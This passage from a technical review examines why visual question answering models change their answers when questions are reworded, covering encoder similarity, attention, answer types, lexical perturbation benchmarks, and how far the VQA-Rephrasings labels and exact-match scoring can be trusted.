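Jolly and Kapoor put most of the loss down to the encoder. They compared BUTD's GRU, which learns about sentences only from VQA questions, with the pretrained SBERT. For each group in VQA-Rephrasings, they averaged the cosine similarity between the vector $u$ of the original question and the vector $v$ of each rephrasing:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average was 0.60 for the GRU (an angle of about 53 degrees) and 0.91 for SBERT (about 24 degrees).

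Jolly and Kapoor also tested how much each encoder depends on keywords. They extracted the keywords from each question with a program called rake-nltk, then encoded the full question and the keywords separately. The average similarity between the two encodings was 0.64 for the GRU and 0.85 for SBERT. They conclude that SBERT concentrates on the keywords that different wordings share, so sentence structure affects it less.

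A high score on the keyword test is not always good. The program treats common words such as "what", "where" and "is" as gaps between keywords, so "basket" is the only keyword in both "What is in the basket?" and "Where is the basket?" An encoder that used only keywords would give these two questions the same vector.

Older VQA models seem to have depended heavily on the words that the keyword test removes. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) fed questions to three models a few words at a time. In 40–49% of cases, the models produced their final answer after half the question. Removing question words such as "what" changed more answers than removing any other part of speech. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) estimated how much each word contributed to a model's answer, and found high values for words like "what", "how" and "there" but often very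 low ones for nouns.

A rephrasing that replaces the question's opening words may therefore be especially likely to change the answer. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Jolly and Kapoor report accuracy separately for rephrasings that keep the opening and those that change it, so the size of this effect on VQA-Rephrasings is unknown.

### Why similar vectors do not explain the answers

The similarity figures are averages for two encoders, and several other explanations fit them. SBERT's developers trained it for this kind of similarity, so its 91% partly reflects that training. Jolly and Kapoor do not report the average similarity between unrelated questions, though a useless encoder that gave every question the same vector would score 100%. To show that similarity matters, they would have had to check whether the rephrasings with the least similar vectors were also the ones that changed the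 answer.

Cosine similarity also doesn't account for which differences between vectors the rest of the model uses. Suppose a question vector had two numbers and the model answered "yes" whenever the second was positive. The vectors (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) have a similarity of 0.995 but get different answers, while (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.60 and get the same answer.

In newer models, too, a paraphrase can be very similar to the original question and still change the answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a separate text encoder to measure the similarity between medical questions and their paraphrases. The average was 0.966 for pairs that changed the answer and 0.969 for pairs that did not. The correlation between similarity and answer changes was −0.09, so similarity accounted for less than 1% of the variation, though a strong correlation was less likely because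 all the paraphrases were close to their originals. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that, in a model that controls robots, the layers where a new wording changed the representation most were not necessarily those with the most influence on the robot's action.

Replacing the encoder gives better evidence than comparing vectors. When Jolly and Kapoor put SBERT into BUTD, the gap between original and reworded questions shrank from 8.9 to 5.3 points, so the encoder matters. But SBERT also differs from the GRU in size, design and training text, and any of these could explain the improvement instead of the higher similarity. Pretraining an encoder on sentences is not always enough either. MUTAN started from the pretrained Skip-thought encoder, yet it lost the most accuracy on rephrasings of the four models that Shah and colleagues tested. It also used weaker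 image features, so the encoder may not be the cause.

Kant and colleagues tested the similarity explanation more directly with contrastive training, which pulled together the joint image-and-question vectors of different wordings. CS(4) rose by only 1.6 points. For Pythia, they report a gain of 1.42 points, but the scores in their table give 5.76. The table's scores for the improved Pythia are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those of a transformer elsewhere in the paper. The gains may have been small partly because the training rewordings were too easy. Kant and colleagues kept only those with an SBERT similarity of at least 0.95, while the human rephrasings in Jolly and Kapoor's test averaged 0.91.

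### Question length and style

Jolly and Kapoor also argue that the rephrasings differ from the questions the models trained on. In *Supplementary material of Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, they plotted the distribution of question lengths. The training and validation questions of VQA v2 had similar distributions, but VQA-Rephrasings had a different one, with questions about a word longer on average.

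The plot shows a difference in length but does not link it to wrong answers. Showing a link would require the accuracy at each length, or a comparison of longer and shorter rephrasings within the same group. A difference of about one word also seems too small to explain a loss of nearly nine points. In later tests, described below, substituting synonyms lowered accuracy even though most questions stayed about the same length.

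The encoder swap better supports a broader version of this explanation, in which style matters as well as length. Replacing BUTD's GRU with SBERT lowered accuracy slightly on the original questions but raised it on the rephrasings, as one would expect if the GRU had adapted closely to the usual phrasing of VQA questions and SBERT had not.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found direct evidence for an effect of style in MedGemma 4B, a medical vision-language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature was strongly active for formal clinical questions and almost inactive for casual ones. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", which ask about the same condition.

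They then studied 158 cases in which a paraphrase had reversed the model's yes/no answer. Undoing the change in this one feature reversed an average of 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and restored the original answer in 23 cases. Switching the feature off for every question lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, while switching off random features had no effect. Rewriting all questions to fit one formal template also lowered the rate, to 12.4%. This is causal evidence, but only from one modern model answering yes/no questions about X-rays.

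Even rewording the text around a question can change a model's answer. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, the most stable of four pathology systems changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied.

### Attention to the image

Shah and colleagues illustrate the next stage, attention to the image, with attention maps from Pythia. In one example, the model answered "yellow" to two wordings of a question and "blue" to two others, though "yellow" was correct for all four. For some wordings, its attention missed the relevant part of the image. After cycle-consistency training, it attended to relevant regions and answered "yellow" every time. In another example, a small change of wording changed the model's answer from "taking off" to "landing".

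These are selected examples, and Shah and colleagues do not report how often attention and answers changed together. The different attention may also not be what changed the answer, since a change in the question vector can alter the answer without going through attention.

Shah and colleagues tried to make Pythia's attention match across wordings, and its accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set fell by 1.34 points. In this experiment, described in their supplement, they added a penalty equal to the distance between the model's attention weights for a question and for the machine-made rewording of it. If unstable attention were the main problem, the penalty should have helped.

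The result does not rule out attention as a cause. Shah and colleagues give no consensus score for this version of the model, so it may have become more consistent while losing accuracy. Some of the machine-made questions were also not valid rewordings, and a model should often attend to different image regions for questions with different meanings. Shah and colleagues suspect that the training had too many objectives to balance, and they left the cause for later work.

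*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020) shows that matching attention need not do such harm. The researchers paired a question that requires reasoning, such as "What season is it?", with simpler questions that people had written about what the image shows. They trained Pythia to use similar attention for both, and measured how often it answered the simpler question correctly when it had the main one right:

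| Training | Consistency | Overall accuracy | Correlation of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 71.73% | 64.95% | 0.71 |
| With the simpler questions added | 76.20% | 64.60% | 0.71 |
| With the simpler questions and attention matching | 76.84% | 64.73% | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra questions. Matching the attention added only 0.64 points to consistency and left accuracy almost unchanged. The paired questions were related but were not rewordings of each other, so the experiment is weak evidence of how attention matching would affect results on VQA-Rephrasings.

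Recent evidence is also mixed. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 200 X-ray questions for which radiologists had marked the relevant area. When the answer changed with the wording, 8.4% of the model's attention fell inside the marked area, compared with 14.2% when the answer stayed the same. They warn that attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced internal values to find which route visual information took to the answer. Paraphrasing never changed the main route. For questions about the positions of objects in synthetic images, 98.0% of answers followed the information at the text positions with the original wording, compared with 86.5% with one paraphrase.

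### Close scores and the type of answer

A difference in the question vector has little effect if one answer scores far above the rest, but even a slight difference can change the model's answer if the two highest scores are close. This would help explain why the similarity of two wordings predicts so poorly whether the answer changes.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* supports this idea with medical questions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it is highest when the model is least certain. In about 82% of random pairs of one unstable and one stable item, the unstable item had the higher entropy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Leaving out the least certain fifth of the items lowered the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%.

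Nobody seems to have published such a test for the older models on VQA-Rephrasings, but Jolly and Kapoor break down accuracy by answer type. The accuracy of BUTD with its GRU fell from 81.27% to 75.73% on yes/no questions, from 41.53% to 33.08% on questions answered with a number, and from 54.98% to 43.52% on the rest. The last group makes up about half the questions and accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall loss.

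A guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, which hides part of the loss in score caused by rewording. The table gives each loss as a share of the score on the original questions. As a rough correction for guessing, the second column first subtracts 50 points from both yes/no scores.

| Model | Yes/no | Yes/no, corrected | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD with a GRU | 6.8% | 17.7% | 20.3% | 20.8% |
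| BUTD with SBERT | 4.9% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| LXMERT, random weights | 7.5% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 20.1% |
| LXMERT, BERT weights | 5.3% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 15.5% |
| LXMERT, fully pretrained | 5.9% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 14.2% |

After the correction, yes/no questions lose nearly as large a share as the open-ended ones. Rewording may therefore disrupt all types of question about equally, with the format determining how often the model gets away with it. (The scores of the fully pretrained LXMERT are less reliable because its pretraining included many of the test questions.)

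Text pretraining roughly halved the relative loss on number questions in both designs. The pretrained encoders may have learned that "how many", "what number of" and "what is the quantity of" mean the same thing, whereas most VQA counting questions use only the first. But better encoding can't make a model good at counting. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was 4, and Pythia got it wrong under both wordings, with and without cycle-consistency training. They note that Pythia had no component for counting.

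### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the effects that a human rephrasing combines, Whitehead and colleagues built VQA P2 (VQA Perturbed Pairings), which they describe in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*. Each question in it is an altered copy of a validation question from VQA v2. There are three types of change:

- Synonyms replace single words, such as "car" with "automobile".
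- Phrase substitutions replace longer expressions, such as "be considered" with "be viewed as".
- Antonyms replace a word with its opposite, such as "open" with "closed".

The first two types use rules from the Paraphrase Database, a collection of over 100 million paraphrases that programs extracted from human-written text. Whitehead and colleagues kept a rule only if the database listed the new expression as equivalent to the old one or implied by it. Antonyms came from WordNet, a database of relations between words.

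They then removed rules that matched no VQA question, rules with words outside the VQA vocabulary, and paraphrase rules with low confidence scores. Because of the vocabulary filter, a wrong answer can't be due to an unknown word. A program applied the remaining rules, sometimes making several substitutions of the same type in one question, and produced 36,175 altered questions. Those with synonyms or new phrases kept the original answers.

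The table gives accuracy before and after the change. None of the models had large-scale pretraining on images and text. The transformer has LXMERT's design. StackNMN and XNM are module networks, which answer a question in small steps, such as finding an object and describing it.

| Model | Synonyms: before → after | Change | Phrases: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 66.3 → 64.5 | −1.8 | 56.7 → 56.3 | −0.4 |
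| Transformer | 64.2 → 61.0 | −3.2 | 54.7 → 53.0 | −1.7 |
| StackNMN | 63.5 → 61.2 | −2.3 | 53.6 → 53.2 | −0.4 |
| XNM | 65.2 → 62.8 | −2.4 | 56.8 → 55.6 | −1.2 |

Synonyms lowered scores by 2.4 points on average, and phrase substitutions by 0.9. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that phrase rules mostly affect linking expressions, which models may ignore, while synonyms also replace the names of objects. This is plausible, but the comparison is not a pure test of synonyms against phrases because the two types of change apply to different questions. Models scored about ten points lower on the questions with phrase substitutions even before the change.

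Neither type moves whole parts of a sentence around, though human writers often do. In *PSF-Med*, such restructuring changed the answer in 10–15% of cases, while synonyms changed it in only 6–8%. The highest rates, 25–35%, came from small changes in how a question asks whether something is present, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?". *PSF-Med* tested newer models on medical yes/no questions, but its results suggest that word substitutions alone understate how often rephrasing changes an answer.

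For consistency, Whitehead and colleagues use the consensus score on pairs, which is the share of pairs in which the model answers both the original and the altered question correctly. They report it by type of change for three module networks, including HybridNet, which combines parts of the other two:

| Model | Synonyms | Synonyms, after Q3R | Phrases | Phrases, after Q3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
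| StackNMN | 64.7 | 70.3 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| HybridNet | 65.0 | 70.8 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| XNM | 67.6 | 72.9 | 60.7 | 61.8 |

Q3R is a training method that penalises a model for using different steps to answer two related questions, but lets the attention maps within those steps differ. In HybridNet, it reduced the average difference between the steps by 93%. The training used the same kinds of substitutions as the test, which probably helped. On the human rephrasings in VQA-Rephrasings, Q3R raised XNM's accuracy by only 0.7 points and its consensus score by 0.4.

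### Antonyms

Replacing a word with its antonym reverses the correct answer, so the new question is not a rewording. For example, if the answer to "Is the window open?" is "yes", the answer to "Is the window closed?" is "no". Whitehead and colleagues applied their antonym rules only to yes/no questions with simple openings such as "is the" or "are these", and used a program to check that the word had the right sense.

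| Model | Original | With antonym | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 86.0 | 73.9 | −12.1 |
| Transformer | 84.2 | 73.0 | −11.2 |
| StackNMN | 84.9 | 74.8 | −10.1 |
| XNM | 85.1 | 74.3 | −10.8 |

These losses are much larger than those for synonyms, but they measure a different failure. A model that changes its answer when a word is replaced with a synonym is too sensitive to wording, while one that repeats its answer when a word is replaced with an antonym is not sensitive enough. A model that always repeated its first answer would score only about 15% on the altered questions, so the models responded to the antonym most of the time.

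The consensus score on antonym pairs was about 76% for all three module networks and rose to between 83.7% and 84.7% with Q3R. Whitehead and colleagues also report a combined score for all three types of change, which rose from 68.8% to 74.4% for XNM with Q3R. Because the combined score includes antonyms, it does not measure consistency under rewording.

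## How far the rephrasings and their answer labels can be trusted

A model that changes its answer after a rewording has made a mistake only if the correct answer stayed the same. VQA-Rephrasings relies on the assumption that it did, because Shah and colleagues reused the original question's ten labels for every rephrasing. If a rephrasing changes the question's meaning, a reasonable answer can be marked wrong, and part of the measured drop in performance then comes from the benchmark rather than the model.

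### Rephrasings that ask something else

Some of the groups that Shah and colleagues chose as examples contain such shifts. The last column below describes an invented scene in which the two questions would have different answers.

| Original | Rephrasing | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a low calorie meal? | Is this meal healthy? | Grilled salmon with avocado and nuts |
| Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats? | What type of boats are mainly in the harbour? | Mostly small sailing boats |
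| Are all the ducks swimming? | Are all of the ducks on the water swimming? | One duck is standing on the bank |
| Do the pillows match the bedspread? | Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar? | Plain pillows in one of the bedspread's colours |

The meal group has two rephrasings about health and one that keeps "low calorie". Suppose all ten annotators said that the salmon was not a low-calorie meal. A model that answers "no" to the two questions about calories and "yes" to the two about health gives four sensible answers, but its CS(1) is 1/2 and its CS(4) is 0. If one annotator had said "yes", the lenient threshold would have accepted all four answers and CS(4) would be 1.

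The rephrasing of the harbour question leaves out the two options given in the original. "Sailboats" is a good answer to the new question but scores 0 if no annotator wrote it. The writing form rejected "What color are the utensils?" for leaving out "plastic", so by the same standard this rephrasing should have failed. The other two rephrasings keep the options but also change the question's meaning. One asks which boats are more numerous, and the other asks which the harbour would be better for.

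This could happen because the writers saw the answer but not the picture. If the answer was "fishing boats", the rephrasing "What type of boats are mainly in the harbour?" could seem safe to them. Shah and colleagues say only that the annotators in the later check saw the original question and its rephrasing. If those annotators did not see the image either, nobody checked the rephrasings against the images.

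The paper and its supplement print 27 complete groups with 81 rephrasings. At least seven of the 81 could have a different answer from the original question for some photographs: the two about healthy meals, the three about the harbour, and one each about the ducks and the pillows. That is about 9%, but it is not an estimate of the share of wrong labels, because the groups were not selected at random and a shift in meaning often leaves the answer unchanged. For example, if the meal is a green salad, "yes" is correct whether the question is about calories or health.

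*Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), which used machine-made rewordings, makes the same distinction. Some of its rewordings were not true rephrasings, but the paper argues that it matters more whether they have the same answer as the original question.

A rephrasing can also keep the meaning but prompt a different kind of answer. If the labels for "How high is the plane in the sky?" are words such as "high" and "very high", a model that answers "What altitude is the plane flying at?" with a figure in feet gets no credit.

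### The objection to human rewordings

In *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead and colleagues object to using human rewordings to test models. They write that people who have just read the original question tend to make it longer, and that a large percentage of the rewordings only add filler phrases. They also find that people sometimes change the meaning or mix several kinds of change in one rewording. They give examples but do not count how often each problem occurs.

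A rephrasing casts doubt on its answer label only if it changes the question's meaning. Filler such as "Would you say" or "in the picture" doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer because of filler has a real fault. If anything, filler makes the test easier than a full rewrite would. Because VQA-Rephrasings mixes different kinds of changes, it is poorly suited to finding out which kind causes a model to fail, but the mixture doesn't invalidate the total drop in performance.

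The second-stage check is a real safeguard against changes of meaning, but the questions about healthy meals and harbour boats passed it.

The substitution rules behind VQA P2 have a similar weakness, because some of them replace an expression with one that it implies without meaning the same thing. Every car is a vehicle, for instance, but "What color is the vehicle?" could refer to a bus in the same photograph. Whitehead and colleagues rely on the quality of the paraphrase database and do not report that anyone checked the finished questions.

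The best argument for human rephrasings is that, as Shah and colleagues point out, people who use VQA systems are likely to phrase the same query in many ways. A rule that swaps one word for another can't turn "How high is the plane in the sky?" into a question about altitude. But the writers were rewriting someone else's question with the answer in front of them, under rules that prohibited very small changes, rather than asking something they wanted to know. Their rephrasings therefore show which wordings people can produce, but not how often people would choose them.

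### Questions with more than one reading

Even a careful writer can change the meaning of an ambiguous question by rephrasing it. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2023), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, discuss the VQA question "What kind of flowers are these?" Some annotators named a species, such as "daisy", and others wrote "purple". Rewording the question as "What species of flowers are these?" or "What color of flowers are these?" makes it fit only some of the original answers.

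To build a dataset of such cases, they started with VQA questions that earlier researchers had labelled as ambiguous, and gave priority to those whose answers fell into several groups of similar size. Crowd workers saw the image, the question and the answers. They decided whether the answers responded to different underlying questions, sorted them accordingly, and edited the question as little as possible to fit each group. They marked 307 of 1,249 examples as ambiguous. After cleaning, 241 remained, with 629 rewritten questions. (These come from the training split, so none of them is in VQA-Rephrasings.)

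Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested 100 of the rewritten questions on other people, showing each question with an answer from its own group and one from a different group. People accepted the two answers about equally often with the original wording, but accepted the matching answer significantly more often with the rewritten question. A small edit can therefore change which answers people consider right, but VQA-Rephrasings uses the same labels for every wording of a question.

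Ambiguity makes the consensus score less precise but does not necessarily lower it. If a writer saw the answer "daisy" and asked about the species, the inherited labels would still include "purple", so a model that gave the colour would get credit for a wrong answer. A right answer loses credit only if none of the ten annotators gave it, for example if they all named a colour. Ambiguity is a bigger problem for text flip rates, which count a switch from "daisy" to "purple" as a fault even if each answer suits the wording of its question.

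Checkers can easily miss a question's second meaning. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that once people settle on one interpretation, they find it increasingly hard to see any other. In a pilot with five crowd workers, pairs of workers agreed on whether a question was ambiguous 73.5% of the time on average.

There is no good estimate of how many VQA v2 questions are ambiguous. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) examined 4,440 questions from VQA v2 and VizWiz, a set of questions from people with impaired sight, and found 165 (3.7%) where it was unclear which part of the image the question referred to. That is only one kind of ambiguity, and the questions were not a random sample. A much broader measure comes from *DLWM* (2026), which found that fewer than seven of the ten annotators gave the most common answer for 18.6% of the validation questions. That share includes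 questions where annotators merely used different words for the same thing.

### The missing human ceiling

Researchers could check the labels directly by showing people the images and having them answer the rephrasings. No published study seems to have done this, so nobody knows what CS(4) a careful person would get. A score of 60% might be far below the human level or fairly close to it.

Human accuracy on ordinary VQA questions is not enough to determine human CS(4), which also depends on whether the failures fall in the same groups of rephrasings. If people had a CS(1) of 95%, their CS(4) could be anything from 80% to 95%.

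In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced VQA benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. They also showed that a baseline depends on how people take the test. In their experiment, 153 participants answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks. On the two-option version, people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9% of the time. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 models tested, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition and 6 scored higher than people in the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the untimed, question-first condition as the standard, with the same questions, answer format and scoring for people and models.

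Another difficulty with VQA-Rephrasings is that someone who answers all four wordings of a question in a row will remember their earlier answers. Giving each wording to a different person avoids this, but makes it hard to separate the effects of wording from differences between people. One solution would be to have each person answer the four wordings over several sessions.

Checking the labels is easier, and a sample would be enough. Ten new answers for each question in 500 random groups would total 20,000, compared with over 1.2 million for all the rephrasings. If 5% of the labels for rephrasings were unusable, researchers could estimate that share to within about one percentage point. The sample should include the original questions, since new annotators sometimes reject the old labels even when the wording is unchanged.

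### How much of the loss bad labels could explain

Without such a study, it is still possible to limit the damage. Let $e$ be the share of rephrasings whose inherited labels are unusable. VQA accuracy for a single answer lies between 0 and 1, so each unusable set of labels can cost a model at most one full point of credit. If $\text{REP}^*$ is the accuracy the model would have had with correct labels, then

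$$\text{REP}^*-\text{REP}\le e$$

The models of 2017 and 2018 scored about 10 points lower on the rephrasings (REP) than on the original questions (ORI). Bad labels explain at most 1.1 of those points if the share of bad labels, $e$, is 1.1%, and at most 5, or about half the loss, if $e$ is 5%.

The 1.1% figure is the share of rephrasings that the second-stage annotators rejected, and these went back for rewriting. Assuming all the replacements were good, another 1.1% would still be bad if the annotators had caught half of the bad rephrasings. If 5% were still bad, the annotators would have caught fewer than one in five.

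The bound is generous because it assumes the model would have earned full credit on every affected question. If it would have earned 65%, as BAN did on the originals, unusable labels could explain at most 0.7 points of the drop when 1.1% of the rephrasings have them, and about 3.3 points when 5% do. At that rate, explaining the whole 10-point drop would require about 15% of the rephrasings to have unusable labels and the model to score 0 on every one.

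That share is high but not unheard of. According to *AutoQA* (2020), researchers in 2015 found that 17% of the paraphrases they had collected from people changed the logical form, a formal version of the sentence's meaning. Keeping the same logical form is a stricter test than keeping the same answer. For example, "restaurants near me" and "restaurants close to my home" have different logical forms, although the answer is the same for someone who is at home.

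Jolly and Kapoor's results give a better limit on how much of the loss bad labels can explain. With SBERT, their BUTD model lost 5.3 points on the rephrasings, and with a GRU it lost 8.9, though the two versions were almost equally accurate on the original questions. Both were scored against the same labels, so bad labels should have lowered their scores by about the same amount. If anything, bad labels should have lowered the SBERT version's score more, because a model that correctly follows a change in meaning is marked wrong if the label stays the same. Bad labels can therefore explain little more than 5.3 points of either loss, and roughly 3.6 points or more of the GRU version's loss must have another cause.

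The consensus score is more exposed. In a group where every answer would otherwise be right, one bad set of labels lowers CS(1) by a quarter and CS(4) from 1 to 0, which widens the gap between them by three quarters. There are three rephrasings per group, so the most that bad labels can add to the drop from CS(1) to CS(4) is

$$3e\times\tfrac34=2.25\,e$$

| Share of unusable labels | Most they can add to the ORI–REP gap | Most they can add to the drop from CS(1) to CS(4) |
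|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 11.3 points |

The score of Kant and colleagues' transformer with back-translation dropped 15.2 points from CS(1) to CS(4). If 5% of the rephrasings had bad labels, scattered at random, and the model got no credit on any of them, its CS(4) with correct labels would have been 52.36 / 0.95³, or 61.1%. Its CS(1) would have been about 70.2%, assuming it did equally well on originals and rephrasings. The drop would then be 9.1 points, so bad labels would account for about 6 of the 15.2 points. If only 1.1% of the rephrasings had bad labels, they would account for 1.2 points. The impossible consensus scores in the 2019 table are a further source of uncertainty.

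### Free-form answers and exact matching

The older models chose from a fixed list of common VQA answers, so they usually answered in the same style as the annotators. Newer models write their own answers, so exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its form.

The style of the training data alone makes a large difference to the score a model can reach. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, calculated the best possible score on VQA v2 for a model that can choose only from the common answers in its training set. The maximum was 92.9% with the list from VQA v2 itself, but 52.7% with a slightly longer list from Visual Genome. They also had people judge the answers of two pretrained models, and found that exact matching repeatedly rejected correct answers, especially when a model had been trained on a different dataset.

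In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) measured how often VQA accuracy gives a low score to answers that people accept. They collected human judgments of about 22,100 answers from several models on three datasets, including VQA v2. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of five people accepted an answer with a VQA accuracy of 0 or 0.3. The consensus score would count the answers at 0.3 as right. People rejected an answer with an accuracy above 0.5 in 1.7% of cases.

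Among 400 of the wrongly rejected answers, 34% were rejected because the question had several good answers, 28% because the model gave more or less detail than the annotators, and 21% because it used a synonym. Some answers had more than one cause. For example, one question asked what was ironic about a photograph of a boat on land. The model answered "there is a boat on the street" and scored 0 because the annotators had written phrases such as "boat on dry land".

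Exact matching lowers the scores on both the original questions and the rephrasings, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the effect. But a question's wording can also change the form of the answer. A conversational model might reply "2" to "How many parking meters do you see?" and "Yes, there are two" to "Do you know how many parking meters are there?" The second reply scores 0, although both are correct.

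Mañas and colleagues proposed a metric called LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), in which a language model grades the answer:

1. A program removes any human answer that occurs less than a quarter as often as the most common one.
2. The language model reads instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the remaining human answers and the answer to be graded. It does not see the image.
3. It writes a short explanation and gives a rating $r$ of 1, 2 or 3, where 2 is for incomplete answers or ambiguous questions.
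4. The score is $(r-1)/2$, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and human judgment. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers had the same order under both.

| Answers graded | VQA accuracy | LAVE with Flan-T5 | LAVE with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 on VQA v2 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| PromptCap on VQA v2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| BLIP, trained on Visual Genome, on VQA v2 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
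| All models and datasets | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

LAVE was clearly better overall, but its advantage was small or absent on VQA v2, where the ten human answers per question already cover many of the acceptable variants. The largest gains came on a dataset with only one answer per question. The language models also made mistakes, such as GPT-3.5 accepting "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

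On VQA-Rephrasings, a metric like LAVE would accept "Yes, there are two", but it would not correct for a rephrasing that changes the question's meaning. It would still compare an answer about healthy food with labels about calories, without access to the image of the meal. It would also add a new source of inconsistency. Exact matching gives the same answer the same score for all four wordings, but a language model given the rephrasing might accept "2" for one wording and reject it for another, and the change would look like a fault in the VQA model. Giving the grader the original question every time would prevent this. Researchers would also have to decide whether a rating of 2 counts as right, and the resulting CS(4) would not be comparable with the published ones.

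Recent tests of rewording handle answers in different ways. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) removes capitalisation, final full stops and extra spaces where necessary before matching, but this does not help with synonyms or full-sentence answers. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) measures whether the answers to different wordings agree in meaning. Quan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so a model can't lose credit for its phrasing, but the options limit how wrong its answer can be if it misunderstands the question. They also checked by hand that their machine-written rewordings kept the meaning.
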